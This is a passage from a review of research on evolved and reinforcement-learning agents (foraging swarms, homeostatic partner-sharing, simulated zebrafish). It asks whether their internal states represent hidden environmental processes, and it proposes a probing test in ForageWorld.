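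These agents therefore can't have a persistent state that represents a distant food patch, even if their behaviour suggests one. Bejjani and colleagues analysed the agents' behaviour but not what their networks encoded, so the experiment is evidence about how much foraging is possible without memory.

### Neighbours as a sign of food

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) did look inside the agents in another evolutionary experiment, *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*. They evolved foragers with recurrent networks by selecting those that had stored the most food at the end of a run. One of their worlds contained 300 foragers and 400 food patches. A forager could see only a short distance along a set of rays, and other foragers could block its view. A neighbour was therefore a useful sign that food might be close, but also a competitor,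 because foragers on the same patch had to share its food.

Chaturvedi and colleagues then removed all the patches, and the foragers still gathered around one another, in effect following a false cue to food. If a forager's response to its neighbours depends on an internal state, that state is now wrong if it means "food nearby" but still right if it means "forager nearby". Foragers with less stored food gathered more closely, so the value of food also affected the response. But hunger could have made them readier to act on an unchanged belief about food, and behaviour alone can't show whether it did.

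They also found hidden units that tracked how much food a forager had stored. In small tests with two agents, they held these units at values that meant low reserves, and the agents came together sooner. The units therefore affected behaviour, and changing them made a forager act as though its own reserves were lower than they were. However, stored food was one of the network's inputs, as it was for Hayes's agents. To learn whether the foragers represented food in the environment, the researchers would have to find the state that responds to neighbours and check whether other signs of food also produce it.

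### Bodies, partners and futile swimming

Research on homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which agents earn reward by keeping their bodies in balance, has mostly focused on behaviour, but *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) includes a hidden process, the energy of another agent. In its simplest task, one agent controls all the food and can either eat or pass some to a partner. The partner's energy drops from high to low with probability 0.1 per step and stays low until the partner eats.

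The agent with the food didn't learn to share when it could only observe its partner's energy. It shared once its own drive included half of its partner's drive, so the information became useful only when the partner's energy affected the agent's payoff. An agent whose drive included its partner's but which couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often and gave more than the partner needed. In principle, it could instead have tracked the probability that the partner still had high energy, which is 0.9ᵏ at k steps after a meal and falls below one half at the seventh step. Giving too much food worked well without this calculation.

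In another version, each agent's energy produced an outward expression, in the same way for both agents. The first agent learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own expression, then applied that decoder to its partner's expression. This is a clear case of reuse, and it would allow a simple test for misrepresentation. If the partner were changed so that low energy produced the expression that usually indicates high energy, the agent should perceive the expression correctly but misjudge the partner's energy. Yoshida and Man measured how long the pair survived and when the agent passed food, and the results show that the inferred energy was useful. But they designed the decoder as a separate component and chose what it should recover, so the agent didn't have to discover that the expression depended on hidden energy.

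*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* describes a way to vary payoff alone. An agent with a body that wears out learns which ways of speaking make a partner willing to protect it. The experimenters restart the agent from the same saved moment with a different bodily condition and, where possible, keep later events the same. The agent's choice of words changes with its condition. The hunger test needs this kind of control, but here the agent's health and expected remaining life are engineered variables, so the experiment doesn't show what a learned state would stand for.

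Comparing an agent with an animal's brain doesn't show whether the agent's state stands for the process, its cues or its payoff either. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, trained a simulated fish with no outside reward, motivating it by differences between a model of its present surroundings and one it had learned earlier. They compared it with zebrafish larvae whose heads were held still while a moving pattern made them appear to drift backwards. Swimming had no effect on the pattern, and the larvae eventually stopped trying to swim. The simulated fish did the same, and its internal activity accounted for nearly all of the explainable variation in the recordings from the larvae.

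Earlier experiments had shown that the larvae need astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, to give up reliably. Astrocyte activity builds up as swimming fails. Researchers can record and manipulate this state, and its effect on behaviour is known. But it might stand for a current too strong to swim against, a picture that doesn't respond to swimming, or wasted effort. A close match between the simulated and real activity is compatible with all three.

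### Whether anyone has run the full test

No published study of agents trained or selected to survive appears to include the full three-way test. Chaturvedi and colleagues came closest. They removed the food while leaving the neighbours that signalled it, and they changed the units that tracked stored food. But they didn't identify an internal state that represented food in the environment and follow it through all of these changes.

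Reward alone may also not produce a state that stands for the process. In Allchin's experiments with hidden automata, networks trained on reward alone learned most of the state of counters with two or three conditions. For counters with eleven conditions, a probe recovered only 31 per cent as much information above the baseline from these networks as from networks trained on the true state. A forager with a survival objective may similarly learn to distinguish only as many patch conditions as its reward makes easy to learn.

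ForageWorld already has most of what the full test needs. An experimenter could train probes for three quantities at a patch the agent has left: the number of cows there now, the number the agent saw on its last visit, and the extra reward it could expect from going back. These quantities are closely related at first but diverge as the cows wander and return. A decoy that looked like a cow but provided no food would serve as the false cue.

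The reward also makes hunger easy to vary. If the other three variables are above half, raising food from 4 to 6 increases the reward per step from 0.3 to 0.5, while raising it from 7 to 9 leaves the reward at 0.5. The extra food is less urgent in the second case but still valuable, because it protects the agent against later hunger. The experimenter would have to use agents trained without the simulator's position labels, because otherwise a readable map of the patches might come from those labels and not from the need to survive.
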